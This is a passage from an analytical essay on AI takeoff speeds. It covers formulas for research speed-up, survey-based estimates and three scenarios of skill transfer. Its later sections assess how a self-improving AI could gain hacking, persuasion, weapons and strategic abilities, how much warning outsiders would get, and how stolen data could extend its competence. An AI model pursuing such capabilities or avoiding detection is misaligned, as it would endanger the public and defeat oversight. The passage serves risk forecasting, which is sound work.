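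Naam estimates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects narrow superintelligence in highly verifiable fields, such as formal mathematics and parts of computer science, but says that superhuman mathematics doesn't automatically bring "superhuman judgment everywhere else". He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

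His estimate would not settle the question of transfer, because the strength of a self-improvement loop does not determine how widely its gains spread. But a weak loop would make transfer less important for forecasting, because companies would have years to collect experience from each field.

### The work that AI cannot hurry

The formula for the effect of faster coding on research applies to any field. If AI does 80% of the work 100 times as fast, the whole project goes 4.8 times as fast. If it does 99% of the work 100 times as fast, the project goes about 50 times as fast, and the other 1% takes up half of the time the project now takes. The work that AI can't speed up is mostly experiment, construction, or waiting for feedback, and in some fields it is most of the job. Suppose that breeding a wheat variety takes ten years, eight of them spent waiting for plants to grow. If AI does everything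 else 100 times as fast, breeding the variety still takes just over eight years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reject the simplest use of this formula, because faster researchers don't have to do the same work in the same proportions. They imagine an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but no faster at carrying them out. Even if carrying them out used to take half of the researchers' time, research could more than double in speed, because each experiment would teach more. If better planning divides the slow part of the work by k, the formula becomes

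speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) / k + p / s)

With p at 0.8 and s at 100, cutting the slow part to a quarter raises the speed-up from 4.8 to 17.

They expect some of this even from a superhuman coder. It would write code about a hundred times as fast, which they estimate would make research about five times as fast. Much of the gain would come from using computing power better. A company could give one project most of its chips for a while, run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they ruined a run and test more variables at once. They multiplied guesses for each of these effects and got 5.8. But the same method gave 417 for a superhuman researcher. They thought that was too high and used 25 instead, based mostly on surveys, so the method deserves only modest trust.

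Better planning would help a farm too. The system could test 40 varieties in one season instead of four, check the soil before sowing so that a badly drained plot didn't spoil the comparison, and skip trials whose results it could predict. Planning helps most where current experiments are wasteful, and least where each trial depends on the result of the last, as in breeding, where this year's plants are the parents of next year's. It can reduce the number of generations needed, but each one still takes time to grow.

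Good planning also requires knowing what is uncertain in a particular field. The evidence that planning could improve a lot comes from AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, including 3.25 times from choosing better experiments. They also used polls about computing power and another team's interviews with five researchers about faster AI staff. These questions were about the speed of AI research, not whether someone with excellent taste in machine-learning experiments would know which field trials to run.

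### Three take-offs

Suppose recursive self-improvement speeds up sharply inside one company, so that within a few months its AI is far better than any person at AI research. What happens next depends on which of those gains carry over to other domains.

| | Skill transfer | Learning transfer | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities soon afterwards | excellent at most cognitive work, including unfamiliar work | excellent at AI research, and improving quickly wherever feedback is fast | excellent at AI research, little changed elsewhere |
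| Warning before it excels in another field | perhaps none | days for some software, years for orchards | however long it takes to build and run training for that field |
| What outsiders might notice | little until the company uses or releases it | trials, sensors and contracts for data | a separate training effort for each field |

Under skill transfer, a farm's owner would find that an AI programmer had become an excellent farmer between one visit and the next. The company developing the AI might get some warning by testing each generation in domains it wasn't trained in, but outsiders would learn the results only if the company shared them. Under learning transfer, the AI still has to collect experience in the new domain, which other people can often see. This gives them some warning, though it could be short if the company already has the data.

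The lack of transfer would not by itself make the system safe. Hacking, persuasion, weapons research and strategy closely match four of the six superpowers on Bostrom's list, and they differ in how much experience they require from outside the system.

Of the four abilities, hacking needs the least outside experience. It shares many skills with programming, and a system can practise on copies of real software inside the company's own data centre, where it gets feedback within seconds on whether an attack worked. It would still need some experience from outside, such as how a particular organisation has set up its network. But it is hard to believe that nothing would transfer from programming to hacking, and a company could train hacking directly in any case. Hacking would probably give the least warning of the four abilities in all three scenarios.

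A system can learn a good deal about persuasion from recorded arguments, sales calls and letters, but it has to try its own arguments on people to find out whether they work. Conversations are quick, and an AI company with millions of users may collect more of them in a day than a salesman has in a lifetime. Whether these conversations improve the system depends partly on what the company records and whether it can tell that someone has changed their mind. Learning transfer could therefore make a widely used system persuasive quite soon, while the same system kept inside a laboratory would improve more slowly.

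Better reasoning about published science could help weapons research before any new experiment, and some of the work is calculation. The rest takes materials, equipment and tests, which are slow and hard to hide. Under skill transfer, the system would make fewer mistakes but would still have to build things. Under learning transfer, it would also have to learn from its failures, which would give other people more chances to notice the work.

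Strategy is probably the hardest skill to learn from inside a data centre. Important political and military decisions are rare, their results can take years to appear, and opponents change their behaviour in response. History provides examples, but it doesn't show what would have happened if people had chosen differently. A system could play any number of war games, but it might become good only at the games. If it did brilliantly on its first attempt at real strategic decisions, that would be strong evidence of skill transfer.

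The abilities can also reinforce each other. A system that had learned only to hack could steal hospital records, company emails or the results of other people's experiments. If its ability to learn had improved as well, it could use this data to become competent in fields where its developers had given it none. It would still have to wait for any experience that nobody had yet recorded.
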